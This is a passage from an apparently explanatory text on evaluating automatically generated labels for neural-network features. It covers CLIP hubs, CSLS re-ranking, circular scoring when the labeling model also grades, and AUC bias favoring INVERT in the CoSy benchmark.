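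The method can therefore detect wrong labels caused by hubs, but not labels that CSLS has made too narrow. If the program has labeled a zebra feature "graphics", pictures of graphics won't activate it much, and the label will score badly. But if CSLS has changed a correct "dog" to "hound", pictures of hounds will activate the dog feature just as well, and the label will still score well. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images, which measure precision, with human ratings of activating inputs, which measure recall.

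### Scoring labels with the model that chose them

Scoring labels by their average cosine with the features or their top images can't reveal hubs if the same CLIP model chose the labels, because whatever made a hub the nearest word also raises its score. In the five-feature example, the original labels have an average cosine of .332 even though three are wrong, while the correct labels average .320. Nearest-word naming always picks the word with the highest cosine, so replacing a label can't raise the score, even if the new label is right. Scoring by CSLS would be just as biased in favor of labels that CSLS chose. Switching to another CLIP model helps only partly, because models trained on similar captions may share some hubs, such as words for photographs.

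An evaluation can also be circular without a shared model if it uses the same score that the labeling method maximizes. The labeling method INVERT, for example, chooses its labels by maximizing AUC, and *CoSy* warns that scoring by AUC may favor it. In the *CoSy* benchmark, INVERT had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect for four of six image models, an equal one for one model and a lower one for one model. By the mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect was ahead for five of the six.

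If no annotations or raters are available, keeping the label fixed and comparing inputs is safer. The program computes the similarity between the label and each input, then correlates these similarities with the feature's activations. As with the embedding scores for written descriptions, a word doesn't score higher for being equally close to everything. The embedding model's other mistakes can still affect the result. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the annotations for the 1,400 ImageNet units with guesses by SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, correlation's score for picking out the correct names fell from .94 to .70.
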